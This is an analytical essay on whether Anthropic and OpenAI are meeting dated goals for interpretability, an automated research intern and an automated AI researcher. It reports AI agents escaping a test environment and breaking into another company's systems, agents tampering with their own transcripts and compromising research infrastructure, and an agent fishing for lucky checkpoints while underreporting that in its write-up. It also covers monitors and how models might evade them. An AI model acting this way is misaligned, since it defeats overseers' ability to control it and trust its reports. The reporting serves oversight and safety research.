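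Anthropic now describes its interpretability work as "making it easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning", and the evidence supports that description. The 2027 goal to "reliably detect most" model problems is much more demanding, and none of these experiments produced both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for a representative set of problems in a current frontier model.

### An incident in which nobody looked inside

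In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is the sort of serious problem that interpretability should detect. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page investigation and OpenAI's own 51-page account for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either.

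The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts, and METR judged that about 7% of the ones it evaluated contained small successful alterations. It could not rule out that it had missed better alterations. METR also could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody appears to have examined the model's activations.

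This doesn't show that interpretability would have failed, or that it was needed. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but that system was not running at the time. An interpretability tool would also have had to be running to help.

Anthropic is not responsible for how OpenAI investigates its models, but its goal is worded as a claim about what interpretability can do. Anthropic could meet that goal with methods that work only in research papers, which would be worth much less than methods in daily use and could leave most of the danger in place.

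### Doubts about reliability

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founding figure in interpretability, came to doubt that the field would ever achieve what he had once hoped. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead and saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

There are good reasons for this pessimism. It is much easier to show that a model contains a mechanism for deception than to show that it contains none. A researcher who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place, or understood 95% of a model whose dangerous behaviour depends on the other 5%. Researchers have no complete account of a model to check their findings against, so they rely on indirect measures of progress. Models also seem to contain many messy rules of thumb and partly learned patterns alongside the tidy mechanisms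 that suit research papers.

Using the methods might also make them less reliable. If a developer trains a model until an internal detector no longer fires, the model may have lost the bad tendency, or it may now represent it in a form the detector can't read. A capable model might even do this deliberately. Amodei's comparison with an MRI scanner doesn't cover this problem, because tumours don't change to avoid being detected.

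These are strong objections to trusting a clean scan of a system much smarter than people. They are weaker against the 2027 goal, which is only to detect most problems in the models of that time. Behavioural tests have deep flaws too, as the Sonnet 4.5 audit showed. A tool that misses many problems is still valuable if it catches some that other tests miss. Even many doubters would keep interpretability as one layer of a company's defences, but they dispute that it could be the decisive one.

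In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped pursuing a complete account of how neural networks work and began choosing problems that bore directly on making advanced AI go well. Nanda and colleagues, who explained the change in December, did not rule out that the more ambitious project would succeed with time and investment, but wrote that it still felt far out of reach.

Their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, shows why they changed their minds. The team had long measured progress by how accurately the tool could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the tool useful. They learned more by testing it on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on features people could understand would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

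Nanda and colleagues concluded that every project should have a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real aim. They would accept one only if success on it would make them believe they were closer to that aim. Amodei's goal names a real aim but no proxy task. The blind test described above would be one. Without a proxy task, Anthropic could publish better tools for years and still be unable to tell whether it was close to the goal.

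Several readers disliked the change. One commented on the post that the most important scientific breakthroughs are almost impossible to plan by starting from their practical benefits, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can reduce the risk a lot. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more practical complaint that a researcher who must beat simpler methods on every task will drop any work that leads to understanding but takes longer to produce results.

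The more ambitious approach has also regained some support since then. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that had convinced them networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. He revisited an early image model in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He now thinks people can understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters.

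Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was in talks to acquire or partner with his employer, Goodfire. If Cammarata is right, one of the main obstacles that Amodei described in 2025 is smaller than it looked. But knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't tell an auditor which combination of neurons would amount to a plan to deceive, so someone would still have to test for that.

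Another commenter on the DeepMind post, who had criticised this kind of interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for writing it because "Most people pivot quietly." DeepMind's team had explained what it stopped doing, why, and which of its earlier bets had gone badly, which is more than most companies do when they drop a dated research goal.

### Anthropic changes direction

A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had previously focused on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year, and it now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and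 generalise.

Lindsey gave several reasons. Claude and other models have misbehaved in ways that matter outside the laboratory. They have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have worked a lot on such investigations, including one into an incident during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

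Like OpenAI's Pachocki, he worried that reading models' written reasoning would catch fewer problems, because models are getting better at thinking without writing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argued that this made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy "white-box" monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly.

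Anthropic has moved people away from the research that was supposed to produce an MRI for AI, but the team now works more directly on detection, which is what Amodei's 2027 goal requires. The goal never required a full understanding of models. Monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words would be a sensible way to pursue the goal.

The other half of the new programme, investigating the causes of known incidents, fits the goal less well because someone has already detected the problem. Investigators may find signs that a monitor could watch for in future, and Anthropic will probably learn how to train better models. But this work doesn't by itself raise the share of problems that interpretability finds first.

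Research that produces results 6 to 18 months after the update will do so between June 2027 and June 2028. That is too late if the deadline was the start of 2027, but if the deadline is the end of the year, some of the work could arrive in time.

Amodei conditioned his longer bet on the trajectory of 2025, and two of the leading teams have since moved away from full mechanistic understanding as their main aim. I think the new priorities threaten that bet more than his nearer goal.

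 A breakthrough along the lines Cammarata describes could still win it for him, as could AI systems that do much of the research themselves.

### Whether the goal still stands

The strongest evidence about progress comes from Anthropic. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's update, Anthropic says that white-box monitoring is not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, though it can already help find problems that other monitoring misses. A method that reliably detected most problems would be a strong candidate for the main defence, so Anthropic comes close to saying that it has not reached the goal. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before the update, similarly says that many monitoring techniques are new, and that how well they work and where they fail are poorly understood.

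If the goal is due at the start of 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly miss it. If the deadline is the end of that year, Anthropic could meet it, but only with much faster progress than the published results show. Anthropic could also declare success under a generous definition of the goal.

Lindsey's opening statement of the team's aims does not mention the 2027 goal, and Amodei's recent writing on policy has moved on to other measures. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June 2026, called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control. His proposals on regulation and public safety gave interpretability no particular role. His 2025 essay could have persuaded legislators to wait for interpretability tools to mature, but in 2026 he advised them to act without those tools.

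Amodei was still interested in interpretability in November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". This is also the reasoning behind the 2027 goal, but he does not repeat the date. Anthropic's separate list of dated safety goals does not replace the 2027 goal, because the company has retired the alignment goal that included interpretability.

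It is too early to say the goal has lapsed, because Anthropic is doing relevant work and, under the later reading of the deadline, has a year left. But the change of priorities four weeks before the earlier deadline was a good time for Anthropic to say which reading it intended and how much progress it had made. A paragraph on this would have helped researchers who joined the field because of Amodei's essay, and the startups and academics he urged to contribute.

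Anthropic would also be a poor sole judge of success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. He explained that they were needed because, although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlighted this explanation in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

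Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, whose role includes verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. They could run a blind test of the interpretability tools on both flawed and sound models, with a comparison group that works without the tools. Anthropic would first have to decide which problems count and what score is a pass. It could make both decisions well before the end of 2027, even if the tools are not ready by then.

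## OpenAI's automated research intern, due September 2026

Anthropic may have until the end of 2027 to meet its interpretability goal. OpenAI's date for an automated research intern has passed, and the company says it built one in time.

Pachocki and Altman announced the goal on 28 October 2025, in a livestream that also covered OpenAI's new corporate structure (OpenAI, 2025). Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to have capable AI research interns by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He called sharing these internal goals and their dates a "somewhat unusual step". He warned that the dates might be "quite wrong", but said the company was organising its work around them. Altman added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." He didn't say which goals, though OpenAI had by then disbanded the team behind its 2023 plan to solve superintelligence alignment.

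In a post summarising the livestream, Altman repeated that OpenAI might "totally fail". He was announcing the goals anyway because he thought their effects could be so large that being open about them was in the public interest. He had given another reason on the livestream, which was that people use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in so many ways that he thought it more useful to name a particular system, set a date for it and "define what that means".

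Both are good reasons for announcing a goal. A government can prepare more easily for a particular kind of research system than for AGI, a term that can mean many different things. But the second reason holds only if the company defines its goal, and OpenAI took months to do so.

### How the definition of "intern" developed

On the livestream, Pachocki said the interns would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. He did not say how much faster research would have to go, or how OpenAI would measure the speedup. Altman's post mentioned hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, but that number measures the intern's size rather than its ability.

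Pachocki first gave a usable measure of the goal in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), published in March. He said an intern would be a system to which researchers could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". On the livestream, he had estimated that the models of October 2025 could handle tasks of about five hours, based on their results in programming contests. If "a few days" means three eight-hour working days, OpenAI was aiming for tasks about five times as long within eleven months. This comparison is rough, because research tasks often lack the clear answers that contest problems have.

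That spring, the host of the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know when it had an intern. According to the transcript Chiang published in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long it could work "mostly autonomously" and how specific its instructions had to be. He expected to be able to give a system a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently in 2026, and thought OpenAI already had most of the pieces for this. He didn't expect to be able to tell it to solve alignment that year.

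| Date | What OpenAI's leaders said the intern would do |
|---|---|
| October 2025, livestream | "Meaningfully accelerate" researchers by using a lot of computing power |
| October 2025, Altman's post | Run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs |
| March 2026, interview | Take on tasks that would take a person a few days |
| Spring 2026, podcast | Carry out specific technical ideas, working mostly on its own |
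| September 2026, declaration | Carry out well-defined tasks that people direct, some of them a few days' work for a skilled researcher |

The final definition is close to what Pachocki said in March, so OpenAI can't have invented it after seeing the summer's results. But it is easier to meet than a definition that combined everything OpenAI's leaders had said. It doesn't require the intern to speed up research or to run on a particular number of chips. It also replaces working "mostly autonomously" with working "under human direction". The two phrases can mean the same thing if a person sets the task and then leaves the system alone, but "under human direction" also allows a person to step in every hour.

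OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested a simpler test in July, when a reporter from The Information asked him about progress towards the intern. He said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the same assignments to interns and agents and asking supervisors to judge the results without knowing who had done them, but it has not published such an experiment.

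### The evidence OpenAI published

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Its evidence concerns the coding agents its researchers use, which are AI systems that write and run programs, start experiments and check the results. OpenAI did not identify any particular model as the intern.

Researchers were using the agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these rates would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that some researchers' agents were using up to $23,000 a day. People can stop using a tool that wastes their time, so heavy use is some evidence that the agents are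 helpful, but it doesn't show how long a task they can manage.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI pointed out that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which could explain part of the rise. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, which is more persuasive evidence than the number of experiments. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents were very good at fixing this sort of problem.

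OpenAI sorted the work its researchers were delegating using a classification by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The classification divides the work of an AI company's researchers into over sixty tasks across six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Writing research and infrastructure code grew most between January and August. 龙 reports in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* that agents' daily output of such code rose by about 198,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, per researcher.

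High-level planning made up only a "minimal" share of the agents' output, which OpenAI measured in tokens. This fits the idea of an intern, but it is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because planning would take up few of the tokens even if agents did a good deal of it. An agent can recommend abandoning an experiment in one sentence, while the code for that experiment may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's separate statement that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue is more informative.

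The most relevant evidence is how often agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths. OpenAI had an AI system examine records of the agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several length bands. OpenAI gives the percentages only in charts, but it states that over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour band had needed at least one human intervention.

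A 4–8 hour task takes a person at most one working day, but the definition includes tasks that take a few days. OpenAI's text gives neither a success rate nor an intervention rate for these longer tasks. If agents often need help with a day's work, they probably need more help with three days' work, since OpenAI found that more complex tasks required more steering.

OpenAI published further figures in November, which Udinmwen reported. Agents completed 46% of 2–4 hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The 46% excludes tasks that agents finished after a hint, and an agent that needs hints can still be a useful intern. But the figure shows that the agents were far from working mostly on their own for days.

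OpenAI acknowledged that its data left out some agent use and that it counted anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It called its measurements preliminary and said the figures easiest to collect, such as the amount of code, were hard to connect to research progress.

The success rates have another weakness, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and the AI grader can determine the outcome of 60, of which 45 are successes. The reported success rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on the outcomes of the other 40. The missing tasks may well be harder than the rest, since it is often difficult to tell whether open-ended research has succeeded. OpenAI also left out points on its chart that represented fewer than 50 sessions or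 50 users. This avoids misleading results from small samples, but it could remove the longest tasks, which matter most for the definition.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

OpenAI's most widely quoted figure was that, by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures how long the agents ran, but Kahn reported it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more cautiously explained both what the figure might sound like and what it meant.

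If 100 researchers each work for 8 hours, they work 800 hours in total, and at OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 their agents run for 2,480 hours. If the researchers discard half of what the agents produce, the useful output falls by half, but the ratio is still 3.1 because the agents ran for the same number of hours.

The ratio can also move in the wrong direction. If a researcher gives the same question to three agents and keeps the best answer, the hours of all three count. If a better model did the same work in half the time, the agents would run for 1,240 hours and the ratio would fall to 1.55.

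The figure still shows how working habits have changed. It equals 24.8 agent hours per researcher per day, or about three agents running throughout working hours or one running day and night. Use varies widely around this average, since spending differs so much between the median researcher and the heaviest users. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked, so the ratio of agent hours to working hours more than tripled in under three months. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers had found uses for the agents, but it doesn't show whether the agents could do an intern's job.

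### Outside tests

Two outside studies published around the same time found that AI agents could not yet do AI research by themselves. Both tested agents on more than an intern's work, so neither directly contradicts OpenAI, but some of the failures they found would also matter in an intern.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has shifted. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

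Both experts rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

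The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. This part of the study supports OpenAI's claim, since much of a research intern's work is running experiments that someone else has designed.

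Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found many of the same failures. Their sample was very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of their core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent. But the reviewers' complaints were specific, and the agents' own AI reviewers had agreed with many of them.

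A month after OpenAI's declaration, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a paper. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method of post-training, which is further training after a model's main training. It compared their results with those of a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

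On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for its method's much slower training, and even that gain seemed to come from copying existing methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the company could do internally.

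These tests are weak evidence of whether OpenAI met its own definition. Neither task was as well defined as an intern's assignment, because the agents had to choose their own approach, and neither agent had a supervisor to tell it that an idea was leading nowhere. The two unpublished papers had also taken months of work, far longer than "a few days". A good human intern might well fail both tests. The tests are much more relevant to the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028.

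One follow-up experiment is closer to an intern's work, because reproducing a published method is a standard assignment for a junior researcher. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the human researchers' paper, and it still could not match their result. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably been trained on the paper, partly reconstructed the method and got the best score of any model, but it also fell short. Owen and Bye concluded that agents had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. However, Epoch AI had asked these agents for something new, whereas a supervisor would have told an intern plainly to reproduce the paper.

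The studies also raise the question of how much supervision an AI intern needs, since a supervisor who has to recheck every result saves less time than the agent's success rate suggests. In Epoch AI's test, both original models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its own records that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, possibly because Epoch AI gave its agents a score to beat and they did not. Their agents readily abandoned attractive claims that the evidence did not support, but ignored explicit instructions about page limits and how long to spend exploring.

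Other tests come closer to the definition but don't show whether it has been met. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. That is a respectable score for a new intern, but much of this work is quite different from building AI models.

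In June, METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The result depended heavily on how METR treated suspect runs. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reported. That is about nine eight-hour days, with a range from less than two days to more than five years of work. METR considered none of its numbers robust. If specialists with access to the model can't tell whether it can handle tasks of two days or two years, OpenAI's confidence about "a few days" needs more support than it has published.

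### OpenAI as its own grader

Gear Live's objection that OpenAI graded its own work is fair even if everyone at the company was honest. The people who defined an intern knew roughly what their agents could do, and the company had publicly set a date. Terms in the definition such as "well-defined" and "a few days" are vague, and it is natural to interpret them in a way that lets the company meet its goal.

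The best defense of OpenAI is that it voluntarily published a lot of data, including some that weakened its case. If it had merely wanted a good headline, it could have declared success without publishing that data. It disclosed that agents needed help with most of the day-long tasks they completed, and that planning was still a tiny part of their work. It used an outside group's classification of research tasks instead of inventing a flattering one. In November it released figures that included a 75% failure rate.

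Even with published data, the assessment is still OpenAI's own. The data helps readers check it only to the extent that the data would have looked different if OpenAI had missed its goal. Spending, agent hours and the number of experiments could all have reached the same levels with agents that managed only two-hour tasks, if researchers used enough of them. Success and intervention rates for multi-day tasks would have been a real test, but OpenAI needed to set a minimum success rate and a maximum intervention rate before September, and it did not set either.

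OpenAI also grades its own models on their capacity for AI self-improvement. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for this, a level of risk that would call for stronger safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. Both statements can be true, because they apply different tests and OpenAI had begun releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. But OpenAI had an incentive to conclude that it had built the intern and an incentive not to conclude that its models had reached the High threshold, while an outside grader would have neither.

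Outsiders can't easily judge from published models alone whether OpenAI has met its goal, because the best evidence is in the company's records of how its researchers work. Anthropic has shown that a company can share such records. METR had what Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls deep access, and spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the project. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

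Pachocki raised the question on the livestream of whether AI meaningfully accelerates researchers, and the METR estimate is an answer for a different company. OpenAI's own evidence was an impression that it said many of its staff shared. The METR estimate makes that impression more believable, since the two companies have similar models. It also shows that an outsider can estimate the acceleration and state how uncertain the estimate is.

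Outside evaluators who are given access may still not be free to publish everything they find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post before publication. OpenAI let METR disclose this requirement and had a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, but a grader who needs the communications team's permission to publish a failing grade is only partly independent. For a goal like this one, it would be better to agree in advance that the grader may publish any verdict, and to limit the company's review to trade secrets and security.

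### What the warning excused

If OpenAI had missed its September 2026 goal, Altman could reasonably have answered the charge of breaking a promise by pointing out that he had clearly warned everyone this might happen. Anyone who made expensive plans that relied on the intern arriving on time had ignored that warning.

The warning had much less effect on people who heard about the goal from the press. Altman called the goal "plausible", but Bellan (2025) reported it under the headline *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Altman isn't responsible for every headline, but he has given enough interviews to know that a goal will spread further than the warning attached to it.

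His warning was also too vague to check. He said on the livestream that OpenAI had "a realistic shot" at a very important advance by September. That could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance, and neither success nor failure would show that he was wrong. If a company attached a probability to each of its goals, no single result would prove it wrong either. But over ten or twenty goals, people could check whether the ones it called 70% likely came true about 70% of the time, and use that record to judge how seriously to take its next date.

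As with the 2023 goal, the uncertainty of research excuses only a failure to get the result. OpenAI still had to define an intern and choose a measure before the results came in. Altman's reason for announcing the goals strengthens these duties, because if the public has an interest in knowing how soon AI will automate research, it has the same interest in being able to tell whether that has happened. OpenAI did report on time and in some detail, which is considerably better than its silence about the 2023 goal, but it fell short on the definition and the measure.

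There is a case for leaving a capability date soft, because a deadline for building more powerful AI should never be so binding that the company can't stop for safety. On 20 July, less than seven weeks before the declaration, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the system it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. A company that had staked its reputation on a firm September deadline would have had more reason to keep going, though there is no evidence that Altman's warning made the pause easier.

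## OpenAI's automated AI researcher, due March 2028

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built a research intern on time and reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 target matters much more, because an AI system that needed little human help could make recursive self-improvement (RSI) possible. Many critics therefore hope that OpenAI will miss or abandon the target.

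### What OpenAI says it will build

In October 2025 Altman called the system a "true automated AI researcher", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described it as fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects. Nine days after the livestream, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that existing systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". The company based this impression partly on how well AI did in intellectual competitions, where someone else chooses the problems.

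By March 2026, Pachocki was describing "a whole research lab in a data center" to MIT Technology Review, made up of many agents that could work indefinitely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, AI could finish experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but he wouldn't yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

Altman and Pachocki's June plan was more modest. They wanted a system that could "increasingly automate" research while staying "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", and believed that by March 2028 AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. In September OpenAI again tied the date to an automated researcher, which it said would work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment.

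AI could speed up research by very different amounts, depending on what counts as a significant fraction of it. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it so quickly that its time is negligible, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed of research compared with before |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

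The actual gains would be smaller, because experiments still need time and computing power. But the table shows why the last few tasks matter. AI is a useful tool at 30% automation, but at 99% people would struggle to keep track of what it was discovering. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, so the steps people still controlled would be the ones slowing the process down.

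OpenAI could arguably claim that it has already met the June wording, since by August its agents were running for three times as many hours as its researchers worked. It has not published a success test for the automated researcher. Kahn's own description of the target is a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but he doesn't specify how good the research must be.

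A fair test would give the system questions that human teams had answered in work not yet published, as Kirgis and colleagues did with two papers. Outside experts would judge whether its results were as good as the human ones. OpenAI has about fifteen months to choose the number of questions, their difficulty and the pass mark. If it waits until it has a system to show, people will have the same doubts they had about the intern.

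### What human supervision adds

The mention of human supervision is the clearest change in wording since October 2025. OpenAI said its intern works under human *direction*, meaning people give it tasks. Supervision is looser. For example, a professor can supervise a doctoral student who chooses the question, designs the experiments and meets with the professor once a month.

The new wording could make the goal easier to meet, because a system that needs people to check its work would now qualify. It could also make the goal harder to meet. OpenAI wrote that it aims to "safely build" the researcher, so a system that nobody could supervise properly would not meet the goal, even if it did excellent research. A safety requirement would be a valuable addition to a capability goal, but OpenAI mentioned neither safety nor supervision when it gave the date a few lines later. It should say whether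 they are part of what it must achieve by March 2028.

Supervision also gets harder as the system improves. If agents produce a hundred times as much research as before, people can check only a small part of it without help from other AI systems. Having a person sign off on results they don't understand could be called "supervision", but it would provide very little safety.

### Why critics hope for a miss

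Critics of Amodei's interpretability goal mostly worry that Anthropic will miss it, but with the automated researcher the worry is that OpenAI will succeed and that RSI will then set off an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", as Kahn reports. One blogger responded to the original announcement by hoping that OpenAI would fail. *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Researcher by 2028* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes press coverage of the plan as an "AI Hazard", which means only that such a system could plausibly lead to harm.

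These critics would be pleased if OpenAI abandoned the date because it could not make the system safe, but they would still have good reason to want an announcement. A quiet delay would leave governments preparing for the wrong date, and rivals might keep hurrying to beat a project that OpenAI had already slowed.

It makes more sense to hold OpenAI to the conditions it has attached to the work than to the date. In September it wrote that if proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it would respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" development or deployment. That is much closer to a promise than anything it has said about March 2028, but it is weakened by the fact that OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

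OpenAI's case for success is that alignment research needs help from capable AI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) pointed out that progress on alignment has often come with progress on AI in general. For example, training models on human feedback was essential to the first AI assistants, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's written reasoning.

His second example also supports the critics. This kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because, as Pachocki writes, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. More capable AI can therefore provide a safety method and later undermine it. An automated researcher might find a replacement, but OpenAI would have to trust that researcher before the replacement existed.

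### What happened when OpenAI paused training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI interrupted its work for safety by pausing reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for their results, on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements.

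On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyberattack abilities, the sort of danger the company's safety framework is meant to catch. It then required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. During the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise in the allocation to other models offset about 85% of the fall.

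This reduced the total computing power in use by just over 2%. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units, they lost about 59, and other models gained about 50. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must already have been using about 293 units. The total therefore fell from 393 units to about 384.

OpenAI rightly concluded from this that researchers will find other uses for computing power when a new rule stops them using it for one model. The restrictions may well have made Astra safer, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI would slow its work towards an automated researcher. Restricting one model need not delay that project if its researchers can keep working with other models.

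In the same post, OpenAI said that the benefits of automated research do not mean that "rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It wrote that the decision to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI could build the automated researcher on time and still reject rapid RSI, for example by limiting the system's computing power or by requiring people to approve each new generation of models before it starts work on the next. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because OpenAI wants the researcher to enable "iterative improvements" in deep learning, and RSI is the repeated improvement of AI by AI. Once the system exists, the speed of that cycle will depend only on OpenAI's restraint or on rules set by others.

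### Pachocki's warnings and his reasons to continue

Pachocki, who leads the research, is among those most worried about it. On the day OpenAI repeated its target, he wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue into RSI. He called for "extreme caution" and said he was concerned that no one was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He also wrote that OpenAI was not prioritizing mathematical research specifically when improving its models, because it considered RSI and automated alignment research more urgent.

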